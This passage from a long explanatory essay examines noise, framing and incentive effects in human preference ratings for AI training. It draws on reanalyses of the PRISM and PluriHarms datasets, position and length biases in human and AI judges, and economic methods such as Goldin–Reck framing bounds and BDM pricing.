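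Lapses also distort the values in a Bradley–Terry model. With a lapse rate of 10%, a rater chooses an answer whose value is higher by 5 about 94% of the time. A model that ignores lapses would estimate this gap as only 2.8, but would estimate a gap of 1 as 0.89. It therefore underestimates large improvements, such as adding a carbon monoxide warning, by a greater proportion than small ones.

Repeating obvious pairs can measure lapses, because an attentive rater should almost never change her answer to them. At a lapse rate of 10%, she would agree with herself on 90.5% of such pairs. Attention checks also detect lapses, using questions that any attentive person should get right. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses to see whether raters noticed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of failed checks,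 incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

A single failed check is weak evidence of carelessness. A rater who guesses at random on 10% of questions fails a two-option check 5% of the time, so she has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten checks. A rater who passes every check may still give unstable answers to other questions, because she can read carefully and be undecided between two similar responses.

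*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking raters' effort by asking them the same question again with checking it by comparing their answers to an expert's. Re-asking has the lower theoretical minimum error if committed raters are consistent enough over time. Given 68% agreement after three days, developers should check that their raters are consistent enough before relying on re-asking.

### Repeated lotteries and weakened correlations

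People also change their answers when money is at stake. In a 1994 study, the economists John Hey and Chris Orme had 80 people choose one lottery from each of 100 pairs, then answer the same 100 questions on another day. One of each person's choices counted for real money. About a quarter of the answers changed. Colin Camerer had found a rate of just under a third in 1989, and Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox found about a fifth in 1997. When Hey later asked people the same lottery questions on five occasions, some became more consistent but others did not.

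By the formula above, if people change a quarter of their answers when questions are repeated, even a perfect theory could predict no more than 85% of the answers. Hey and Orme suggested that economists might do better to study the noise than to invent more alternatives to expected utility theory. Some of the changes may not be noise, because some people switch on purpose when they see a question again.

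Noise in two measures also makes the relationship between them look weaker. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't noise. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose raters who value thoroughness also tend to value caution, with a true correlation of 0.8. If half the variation in each measure is noise, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. A developer might conclude that the two preferences are only weakly related.

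Researchers can correct this by measuring each preference twice. The correlation between the two copies of a measure estimates its reliability, here 0.5, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 recovers 0.8. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) developed a more general correction, which uses each copy to correct for noise in the other, and applied it to surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. Earlier experiments had found that women entered competitions less often than men with similar measured confidence and attitudes to risk, and economists had attributed the remaining gap to a distaste for competition. When Gillen and colleagues corrected for noise in those two measures, the remaining gap largely disappeared.

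The correction works only if the errors in the two copies are independent. If raters remember their first answers, the copies might correlate at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the corrected figure would be 0.5 instead of the true 0.8. A habit of giving high scores to everything causes a similar problem, because it affects both copies.

The same issue arises when people rate AI models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people how important qualities such as factuality were to them, and later which qualities had led them to favour a particular model. The answers correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may be responsible. Noise could also explain part of the weak correlation, but they asked the general questions only once, so the correlation can't be corrected for noise.

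### Inconsistent scores in two rating datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings used to train AI systems don't express a preference. They reanalysed two datasets. One is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues built, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100 with a slider. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

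Neither dataset includes planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs.

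The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. An appendix to the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and an inconsistency rate of 55% instead of 20%. The rate barely changes whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which is odd if it measures unstable judgement. A possible explanation is that the larger pool consists mainly of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, which would make up to about 48,000 pairs. In that case, a 15-point gap may just mean that the rater liked one answer more.

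Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave a reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. They sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content:

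- They called 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real view.
- They called 14 (32%) constructed preferences, which people form while answering.
- They attributed 4 (9%) to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt.
- They judged the remaining case to be a real but unsettled preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because they selected only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. The sorting also depended on content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. Four of the nine PRISM examples they describe include a score of exactly 50, possibly because people left the slider in the middle.

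Kirk and colleagues had looked at repeats without selecting them for inconsistency. They also found 44 cases, though a different set, in which one person scored identical responses to the same prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. However, most of these people saw the identical responses together and could easily have matched the scores. Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' cases may have the same problem, because PRISM showed two responses from a single model side by side after the opening turn. Neither analysis is a good substitute for asking people again a few days later.

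For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' harm scores across seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, yet scores within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but raters scored the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

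The gaps between scores seem to have different causes in different pairs. For the reactor prompts, the average score was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, which suggests a framing effect or a real difference in meaning. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were nearly identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart. Their changes must have largely cancelled out, as noise would. Without exact repeats, we cannot tell how many of the large gaps the wording caused. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and seven pairs are too few to represent the other prompts in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with 15 people and two pairs of wordings, and found a significant shift for one pair.

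Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They measure inconsistency without repeating questions, by dividing the variance of a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

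But a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious prompts on the same theme can have a high ratio, while one who scores everything on that theme at 90 can have a low ratio. Li and colleagues built their prompts to span a range of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary somewhat within a theme. The 13-point difference may therefore reflect raters' standards more than their stability.

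The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Adding these gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Small panels will sometimes change their verdict on borderline prompts regardless of how consistent the raters are, so a useful comparison would be with panels drawn from a randomly chosen half.

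Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model. Removing permissive raters could make the training data more uniform but exclude people who sincerely disagree. They also found that inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, and that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted it. This is a reason to repeat questions on every important topic instead of looking for a type of rater who is inconsistent.

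### How many repeats a study can afford

Repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five raters make 2,000 judgements each at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5% adds 500 judgements, which raises the total cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

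The minimum of 15–20 repeats is too low to measure one person's noise. If a rater's true agreement is 68%, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 20 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish her from someone who clicks at random. With 100 repeats, as in the example, the margin is about 9 points. Pooling all 500 repeats would reduce it to about 4 points for the group, or somewhat more if the raters differ from one another.

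Repeating twenty pairs is enough to identify a rater who clicks at random, if one option in each pair is obviously better. An attentive rater might give the same answer both times on 19 of the 20, while a random clicker would average 10. But obvious pairs would make the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy look too high, so a developer who wants to estimate that ceiling should repeat a random sample of ordinary pairs.

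A gap of 20 items is also risky for text, because a rater could easily remember a page about boilers for longer than that. Spreading the repeats over several days, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, costs little more if the raters are coming back anyway. At least some repeats should keep the answers in the same positions, so that the developer doesn't mistake a bias toward the left-hand answer for noise.

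Showing some pairs four times would help narrow the range for the ceiling. Three showings would narrow it no further than two, because the chance of three matching answers depends on the same average as the chance of two. With four showings and 68% agreement between any two, the answers would split evenly on about 15% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 24% if the rater was certain about some and guessing on the rest. A few hundred pairs would be enough to tell these cases apart.

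## Varying wording and order to detect framing effects

Repeating a question exactly shows how much a rater's answers vary when the question stays the same. A developer can then test whether wording or layout pushes answers in one direction by changing that feature, keeping the options the same, and checking whether answers disagree more than they do across exact repeats.

### Disagreement within and across versions

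The developer first writes two versions of the question that should get the same answer. For the boiler pair, the thorough answer could be on the left in version A and on the right in version B. She shows each version twice to the same raters, some days apart, and has half of them start with A and half with B. Psychologists call this counterbalancing. Choosing the layout at random also balances it on average, but small samples can be uneven. If a coin toss decides the layout of each of 20 pairs, one layout will come up at least 13 times in about a quarter of such studies.

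Suppose raters give the same answer 80% of the time when they see the same version of a question twice, and 65% of the time when they see two different versions. Their answers differ in 35% of the cross-version comparisons, but noise alone would produce 20 of those percentage points, so framing accounts for only the other 15.

Those 15 points reflect a larger effect than they might suggest. If a rater picks the thorough answer with probability p in version A and q in version B, and each reply is independent of the others, then

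average agreement within versions − agreement across versions = (p − q)²

An excess of 0.15 therefore means that changing the version typically shifts the probability of a choice by √0.15, or about 39 percentage points. The shifts can go in opposite directions on different pairs, so the developer also needs to compare how often raters choose each option in each version.

A developer testing for framing effects should repeat both versions of a question, because answers to one may be noisier than answers to the other. Suppose a rater chooses a given option with probability 0.9 under version A and 0.6 under version B. If the answers are independent, two of them will agree 82% of the time within A, 52% within B and 58% across the two. A developer who repeated only B would find more agreement across versions than within one, and would miss the 30-point shift in how often the rater chooses that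 option.

Deciding which versions are equivalent takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking which features would still matter if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. If the developer picked an answer about a boiler for the rater, its length would still affect her, so length is part of the option. Position is part of the frame, because it would make no difference to her which side of the screen the answer had been on.

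### When averaging removes a bias

Many developers randomise the position of the answers and pool the results. This cancels a bias only if the two orders shift raters' choices by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Suppose the thorough answer is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the rater also favors whichever answer is on the left by 1. She picks the thorough answer 88% of the time when it is on the left (a gap of 2) and 50% when it is on the right (a gap of 0). Averaging the two gaps recovers the true value of 1. Pooling the choices gives 69%, which still favors the thorough answer but corresponds to a gap of only 0.8.

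Swapping the order of two answers cancels order bias only if the two orders push raters in opposite directions, and they may not. A rater might read from left to right and stop at the first answer that seems good enough. If the short answer is on the left, she chooses it without reading the thorough one. If the thorough answer is on the left, she tires halfway through and moves on to the short one. Both orders favour the short answer, so swapping them removes none of the bias. Two wordings of a question can also bias raters in the same direction, and the pooled data would not show it.

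Even a balanced design pulls an average towards 50%, as Goldin and Reck (2020) point out for referendums in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Suppose 50% of voters always vote yes, 20% always vote no, and 30% follow whichever wording they get. Randomising the wording gives a yes vote of 65%, just short of a two-thirds majority, although 71% of the voters with a consistent view voted yes.

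Balancing the order across a dataset also leaves the bias in each individual judgement. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator trained on replies in random order. It still favoured the first reply in 75.8% of pairs. An early test gave an accuracy of 94.9% because it always put the better reply first. The remedy was to score each pair in both orders and average the two scores.

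### Counting only choices that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel treat x as better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame, so their rule needs no averaging. It ranks the thorough boiler answer first if the rater picks it whichever side of the screen it is on, and leaves the pair unranked if she picks the left-hand answer both times.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting rankings never form a cycle, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set beats. Under their rule, a person's own choice never counts as a mistake. They show that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs.

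However, the rule may leave many pairs undecided. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Under the rule, either could be her best option, since she picks strawberry when the choice is easy and nothing when she sees the full range. An analyst can exclude choices made under confusion or manipulation, but has to justify the exclusion on other grounds, because the choices themselves do not show which of them to trust.

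Noise makes the rule much harder to use with raters. At 80% agreement on exact repeats, a rater gives her usual answer about 89% of the time if all pairs are equally hard. Asked four times, she would contradict herself at least once on 38% of pairs, and asked ten times, on about 70%. Strictly applied, the rule would leave all those pairs unranked even if framing had no effect, and asking more times would leave more pairs unranked. A workable substitute is to rank x above y if the rater chooses x most of the time in every version. This no longer guarantees a ranking without circles, and it relies on the majority being right within each version, which lopsided noise can prevent.

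### People who each see only one frame

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs choices from the same person under several frames. Goldin and Reck's method works when each person answers once, under one of two frames. It rests on four assumptions:

- A person's preference does not depend on the frame.
- The frame she gets is unrelated to how she would choose, which random assignment ensures.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
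- Nobody moves against the frame, by choosing x only when the frame favours y.

Suppose 70% of raters choose x when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right, and that the left is the favoured side. By the last assumption, anyone who picks x on the right would also pick it on the left, so 40% of raters always choose x. The 30% who pick y even when x is on the left always choose y. The remaining 30% follow the frame. Among the consistent raters, the share who prefer x is

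40 / (40 + 30) = 57%

The preferences of the frame-followers are unknown, so the share of the population that prefers x could be from 40%, if they all prefer y, to 70%, if they all prefer x.

The assumption that nobody moves against the frame is doubtful for screen position, since some people may lean left and others right. If 10% of raters always pick the right-hand answer, then only 30% consistently choose x and 20% consistently choose y, so the true share choosing x among consistent raters is 60%. Goldin and Reck show that raters who move against the frame always pull the estimate towards one half. Without the assumption, the 57% is only a minimum for the share among consistent raters, and the share of the whole population who prefer x could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Most people could prefer y even when a majority picks x under both frames. Raters who click at random have a similar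 effect, because the method counts half of them as consistently choosing x and half as consistently choosing y.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake in both frames. A rater who skims will miss the carbon monoxide warning whichever side of the screen it is on, so the method will record a consistent preference for the short answer.

### From consistent people to everyone else

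People who follow the frame may not want the same things as people who don't. Goldin and Reck tested this on pension enrolment at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the plan, and 49.1% did. The firm then enrolled new employees unless they opted out, and participation rose to 85.9%. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent across the two defaults, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

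They then compared groups of employees by pay, age, sex and race. Groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol, which suggests that employees who followed the default were less keen on the pension. How much less depends on why they followed it:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them preferring to enrol | Share of all employees preferring to enrol |
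|---|---|---|
| They resemble consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They had too little at stake to make an active choice | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The comparison of groups is evidence against the first row, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. For raters of AI outputs, the third seems the most natural starting point. Someone who finds two answers nearly equal has little reason to resist a bias toward the one on the left, so the raters who do resist it probably have stronger views.

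A developer could test this by making some raters less susceptible to the frame. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with an internet company that asks customers for permission to use their data. At first, 40% always agree, 35% always refuse and the rest accept the default. Suppose simpler privacy controls raise the share who always agree to 45% and the share who always refuse to 50%. Of the 20% of customers who have become consistent, only a quarter agree, compared with 53% of those who were consistent before.

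With raters, the equivalent might be to give a random half of them more time. The test is valid only if extra time makes nobody more susceptible to the frame and does not change what anyone prefers. The second condition is doubtful for long texts, because a rater with more time may also mind a long answer less. The test also does not reveal the preferences of raters who still follow the frame even with extra time.

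### When no amount of data shows the better frame

A developer may want to know which layout brings raters' choices closest to their preferences. Benkert and Netzer (2018) prove in *Informational Requirements of Nudging* that when people decide in certain ways, no amount of choice data is enough to determine this.

Suppose a person ranks four options c, a, b, d, from best to worst. She is satisfied with either of her top two, so she takes whichever she sees first. In alphabetical order she picks a over c, and in reverse order she picks c over a. Her choices between those two depend only on the order, so an observer cannot learn from them which she prefers, or which order leads her to the better option.

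Now suppose she has the same ranking but uses a search engine that puts two options on each page. She picks the best available option on the first page and turns to the second only if nothing on the first is available. When a and b are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers a to b and c to d. When a and d are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers a to d and c to b. Her full ranking is still unknown, but a and c must be her top two, so the best first page contains them.

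When a person takes the first satisfactory option, her choices have a property that Benkert and Netzer call frame cancellation. If the ranking she shows under one frame were her true ranking, she would still make the same choices under every frame. An observer therefore can't tell her true ranking from the one she shows, and can never rule out any frame as worse than another. Choices also have this property when people always accept the default.

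Both results assume that the observer already knows how the person decides. Two raters could match each other's choices in both layouts of the boiler pair, one because she takes the first adequate answer and the other because she never scrolls down to the second. Moving the second answer up the screen would help only the rater who doesn't scroll. Benkert and Netzer suggest using eye-tracking or browsing records to tell how a person decides. Some frames, such as certain defaults, can be removed, which would avoid the problem, but two answers always have to appear in some arrangement.

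### Position effects in raters of AI outputs

Measured position effects in people are mostly small. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 participants in the PRISM study back to talk to four AI models side by side, in random positions. Participants ranked the model in the first position best in 24.1% of trials, the second in 23.2%, the third in 24.1% and the fourth in 28.6%, so only the last position had a clear advantage. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time.

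AI stand-ins for raters are much more sensitive to position than people are. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant. When it held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%. A developer who pilots a layout on simulated raters could therefore see a large position effect that people don't show.

Position bias can be impossible to measure when the better answers tend to appear in the same position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people picked the first of four options 38.2% of the time on a set of science questions where the correct answer always came first. The researchers treat this as a sign of position bias, but people who knew some of the answers would produce the same figure. On questions with shuffled options, people picked the first 20.9% of the time, less than the 25%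 expected by chance. *PerSo* (2026) has the same problem in its human data, because the right answer was usually second. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a 5.1% difference between positions may exist because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

Average shares can also hide biases that cancel out. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) presented each pair to AI judges in both orders. The judges picked the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. The net bias towards the first position is 10.8 points, but the verdict changed with the order in 19.2% of comparisons. Noise would add equally to the 15.0% and the 4.2%, so it could explain at most 8.4 of the 19.2 points. An even split between positions among human raters likewise doesn't rule out strong individual biases. To find them, a developer has to show the same rater both orders.

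### Length effects

Length has a larger effect than position in the human data. In the PRISM-X experiment, each extra 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Opening responses averaged 355 characters for models trained on people's preferences and 306 for the untrained model. At that rate, length alone would give the trained models about 1.25 times the odds. The actual figures were 1.46 for a model trained to adapt to each individual and 1.31 for one trained on everyone's preferences together. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the first kept a significant advantage and the second lost much of its lead.

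In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and AI judges did so in 64.9%. The two groups hardly differed when the responses were similar in length, but when one response was at least twice as long as the other, the AI judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since they often contain more detail, which a rater may want. Swapping the positions of two answers can't show whether raters prefer detail or just length, because each answer stays the same length. A developer could instead pad an answer with words that add no information and see how often raters pick it over the original. If they favor the padded version, that would be hard to attribute to a preference for detail.

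### Instructions and interface

Instructions vary a great deal between projects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI researchers who trained models to follow instructions openly said they were aligning the models to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the guidelines, answered raters' questions about hard cases and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told 3,603 raters in five countries to give their own opinions and not to apply an outside standard. Answers from the two projects therefore mean different things, even where the question on the screen is the same.

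There is less evidence on how much instructions or layout affect the answers. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers kept words such as "first" and "left" out of their interface to avoid order effects, but they did not test whether such words changed the answers.

### Training raters to fit a model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out to change people's answers. They taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One model of their choices, partial return, adds up the points scored along each path. Another, regret, measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones. A path that collects coins while heading away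 from the goal can rank above the other path under partial return but below it under regret.

The team tried to bring people's answers closer to one model or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, to groups of about 40. Answers moved significantly towards whichever model matched the display.
- They taught groups of ten to calculate one of the two quantities. This also worked for both models, but when participants moved on to a different game, only the training in partial return carried over.
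- They changed the question for groups of nine. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Wording can also shift answers in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model, based on expected results. Answers shifted significantly towards the regret model instead.

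Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. That is believable, because the researchers had taught everyone the game's scoring. But the training did change how people ranked the paths, and in that sense it altered their preferences. It is probably better to say that the participants were answering a different question. The team notes that winning a lottery is better than losing when judged by partial return, while buying the ticket is a poor decision when judged by regret. Someone can sincerely hold both views, so neither answer distorts the other.

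Answers can fit a model better without being more informative. People trained in partial return fitted that model better than untrained people did, yet the reward function learned from their answers led to worse play. The team attributes this to a weakness in learning rewards from partial returns. They could spot the problem only because they knew the true scoring, which nobody knows for boiler advice. The results apply more directly to AI agents that act over many steps than to ordinary comparisons of single AI responses, where the competing models largely coincide.

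A developer who wants to train raters should first decide which question she wants them to answer, and leave some raters untrained for comparison. Asking the trained raters whether their answers still reflect their own views is a weak check, because participants in the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments failed to notice when researchers had swapped their choices.

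## Payment for truthful answers and questions with known answers

A rater can understand a developer's question and still answer carelessly, or say what she thinks the developer wants to hear. Economists address this problem by making what participants receive depend on their answers. Someone who chooses a mug over a pen in an economics experiment usually takes the mug home, so a careless or flattering answer could leave her with the item she likes less. Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible if a participant does best by answering truthfully.

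### Paying for one decision

Experimenters want many answers from each person, but paying for all of them can change the answers. An explainer from Ohio State University compares this to choosing shoes one at a time, because a left shoe is worth much more to someone who already has the right one. Similarly, when every answer is paid, a person who hates risk may choose a stock over a safe bond in every question, because a collection of many stocks is fairly safe.

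The usual remedy is to pay for one decision, drawn at random at the end. Participants then have reason to choose the option they prefer in every question, because only their answer to the question drawn affects their payment. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, note that this also helps to stop participants from hedging one choice with another, or from choosing differently as their winnings grow. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, in *Incentives in Experiments*, prove that paying for one random decision is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme if the experimenter assumes only that participants never choose a gamble when a clearly better one is available.

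Even so, the economist Charles Holt pointed out in 1986 that someone who treats the whole session as one gamble and doesn't follow expected utility theory may answer a question differently than if it were the only one. Random payment also lowers the stakes of each question. If the better option is worth $1 more and there are 100 questions, carelessly choosing the worse one costs a penny on average.

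### Pricing against a random number

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method in 1964 for rewarding people who state prices honestly. A participant states the most she would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the random price is no higher than her bid, she buys the item at the random price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Her bid determines whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she gains nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to her.

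Suppose she values the item at 6. If she bids 8 and the random price is 7, she pays 7 for something worth 6 to her and loses 1. If she bids 4 and the price is 5, she misses a purchase that would have gained her 1. A bid of 6 avoids both mistakes, whatever the random price is.

The penalty for a mistake is small, though. If every price from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an honest bid of 6 earns her 1.80 on average, and a bid of 4 or 8 earns 1.60. A bid off by 1 costs her only 0.05. She needs to understand the rule, because she will learn very slowly from losses this small.

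### A card worth two dollars

Many people do not understand the BDM method. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (2012; journal version 2014), Cason and Plott gave participants a card worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. Participants received a randomly drawn price if it was at least as high as their offer, and $2 otherwise. The right offer was $2 whatever their tastes, but only 16.7% of participants came within five cents of it on their first try.

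Cason and Plott concluded that some participants had mistaken the rule for one that pays sellers their own offer. Under that rule, asking for more than the card's $2 value would make sense. With random prices up to $6, the best offer would be $4, which would succeed a third of the time and earn a $2 profit. Under the real rule, someone who asks for $4 turns down $3 for a $2 card whenever the random price is $3.

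Everyone here had the same preference, and the errors in their offers came from the rule. An analyst who did not know what the card was worth would probably have wrongly concluded that people's preferences depend on their circumstances. Owners seem to value the card at more than $2, which looks like attachment to a possession. If the range of random prices also sways their offers, that looks like a framing effect. Both patterns are standard evidence that preferences depend on circumstances.

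Confusion probably does not explain all such evidence. Even among people who have shown that they understand the rule, sellers ask for more than buyers offer. The mistake also does not easily explain the preference reversals that Grether and Plott found using the same pricing rule. A seller who thought she would receive her own asking price would overprice both bets but still put the higher price on the one she valued more.

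Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the original result. Participants did much better in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* (Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues, 2021), a study of 200 people in seven Ugandan villages, in a region with low literacy. They first swapped a practice voucher for cash. They then said what they would pay for a voucher worth 1,400 shillings, about 30% of a day's farm wage, and answered questions about what would happen at different prices, after which they could change their bids. About 86% bid optimally, and the share hardly varied between four versions of the procedure.

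The two studies differ in several ways, so the gap between 17% and 86% doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Ugandan participants were buying, not selling, and prices came in steps of 200 shillings, which hides small errors. Still, the result suggests that careful explanation matters more than schooling. It is weaker evidence about whether people can price something that has no value printed on it.

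Explaining the payments in more detail can also make answers less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a leading scheme for paying people to report how likely they think something is. Participants who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully than those who did not, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose among the payments on offer, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same economists conclude that the most popular schemes of this kind discourage truthful answers.

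### What changes when the money is real

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. In 1995, Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström reported that 41% of one group said they would buy a juicer at a given price, but only 11% of another group bought it when they had to pay. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and real prices. The median ratio of hypothetical to real price was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few ratios were very large.

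Stakes also affect attitudes to risk. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became much more cautious when real prizes grew 20-fold or more, but hardly changed when the larger prizes were imaginary.

Paying real money doesn't prevent confusion, however. When about 2,600 people online priced cards worth $1 or $3 under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rule, their offers were off by about half the card's value on average. The error was about that large whether their answers were certain to count, had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance of counting, or were hypothetical. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone imagining buying a juicer can forget what else she needs the money for, whereas someone pricing a $3 card has little to imagine.

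Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for prices that the raters never had to pay. The most important question for AI outputs is whether raters exaggerate all their prices by the same proportion. Inflating every price by a third would not change which of two models wins, but the result could change if raters inflate the prices of worthy-sounding improvements, such as safer medical advice, more than those of improvements in style.

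### Lines of known length

The $2 card has an induced value, meaning that the experimenter sets its worth by promising to pay that amount for it. Vernon Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976). It mainly requires that participants want more money and care about little else in the task. If they do, any departure from the best-paid choice is an error rather than a matter of taste.

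Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, used the idea to study noise directly. They paid 119 people to choose the longer of two lines. Participants could see only one line at a time, but could switch between them as often as they liked. Each person judged 60 pairs twice, once at a high rate of pay and once at half that rate. At the high rate, payment rose from nothing for a line of 120 pixels to $20 for one of 320, or 10 cents per pixel. Participants were paid for one of their choices at each rate.

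The table gives the percentage of choices in which participants picked the longer line.

| Difference in length | Longer line is 160 pixels | Longer line is 240 pixels | Longer line is 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 5 pixels | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 10 pixels | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 20 pixels | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |

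The majority picked the better line in 59 of the 60 pairs, and the lines in the remaining pair differed by a single pixel. The noise in this task was not lopsided enough to reverse a majority, a possibility that choices alone can never rule out. This is reassuring, though people have little opportunity to skim when judging a line.

The rows of the table show that people spotted a 10-pixel difference more often when the lines were short, although it was worth $1 at the high rate regardless of the lines' length. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each pair separately would estimate the gap at 2.14 for the shortest lines and 1.27 for the longest. Choice frequencies here measure how easily people can see a difference, which is only loosely related to what the difference is worth to them.

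Duffy and Smith also asked which error distribution fits best. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if each option's error has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such errors is logistic. Gumbel errors fitted better than normal errors in 17 of 18 comparisons. In simulated data with a known error distribution, their method identified the distribution at least 92% of the time, but the simulated people were all identical. In the models that gave each person her own precision and her own bias to one side, Gumbel errors fitted almost no better than normal ones. Pooling people who differ in precision could make Gumbel errors fit better even if each person's errors were normal.

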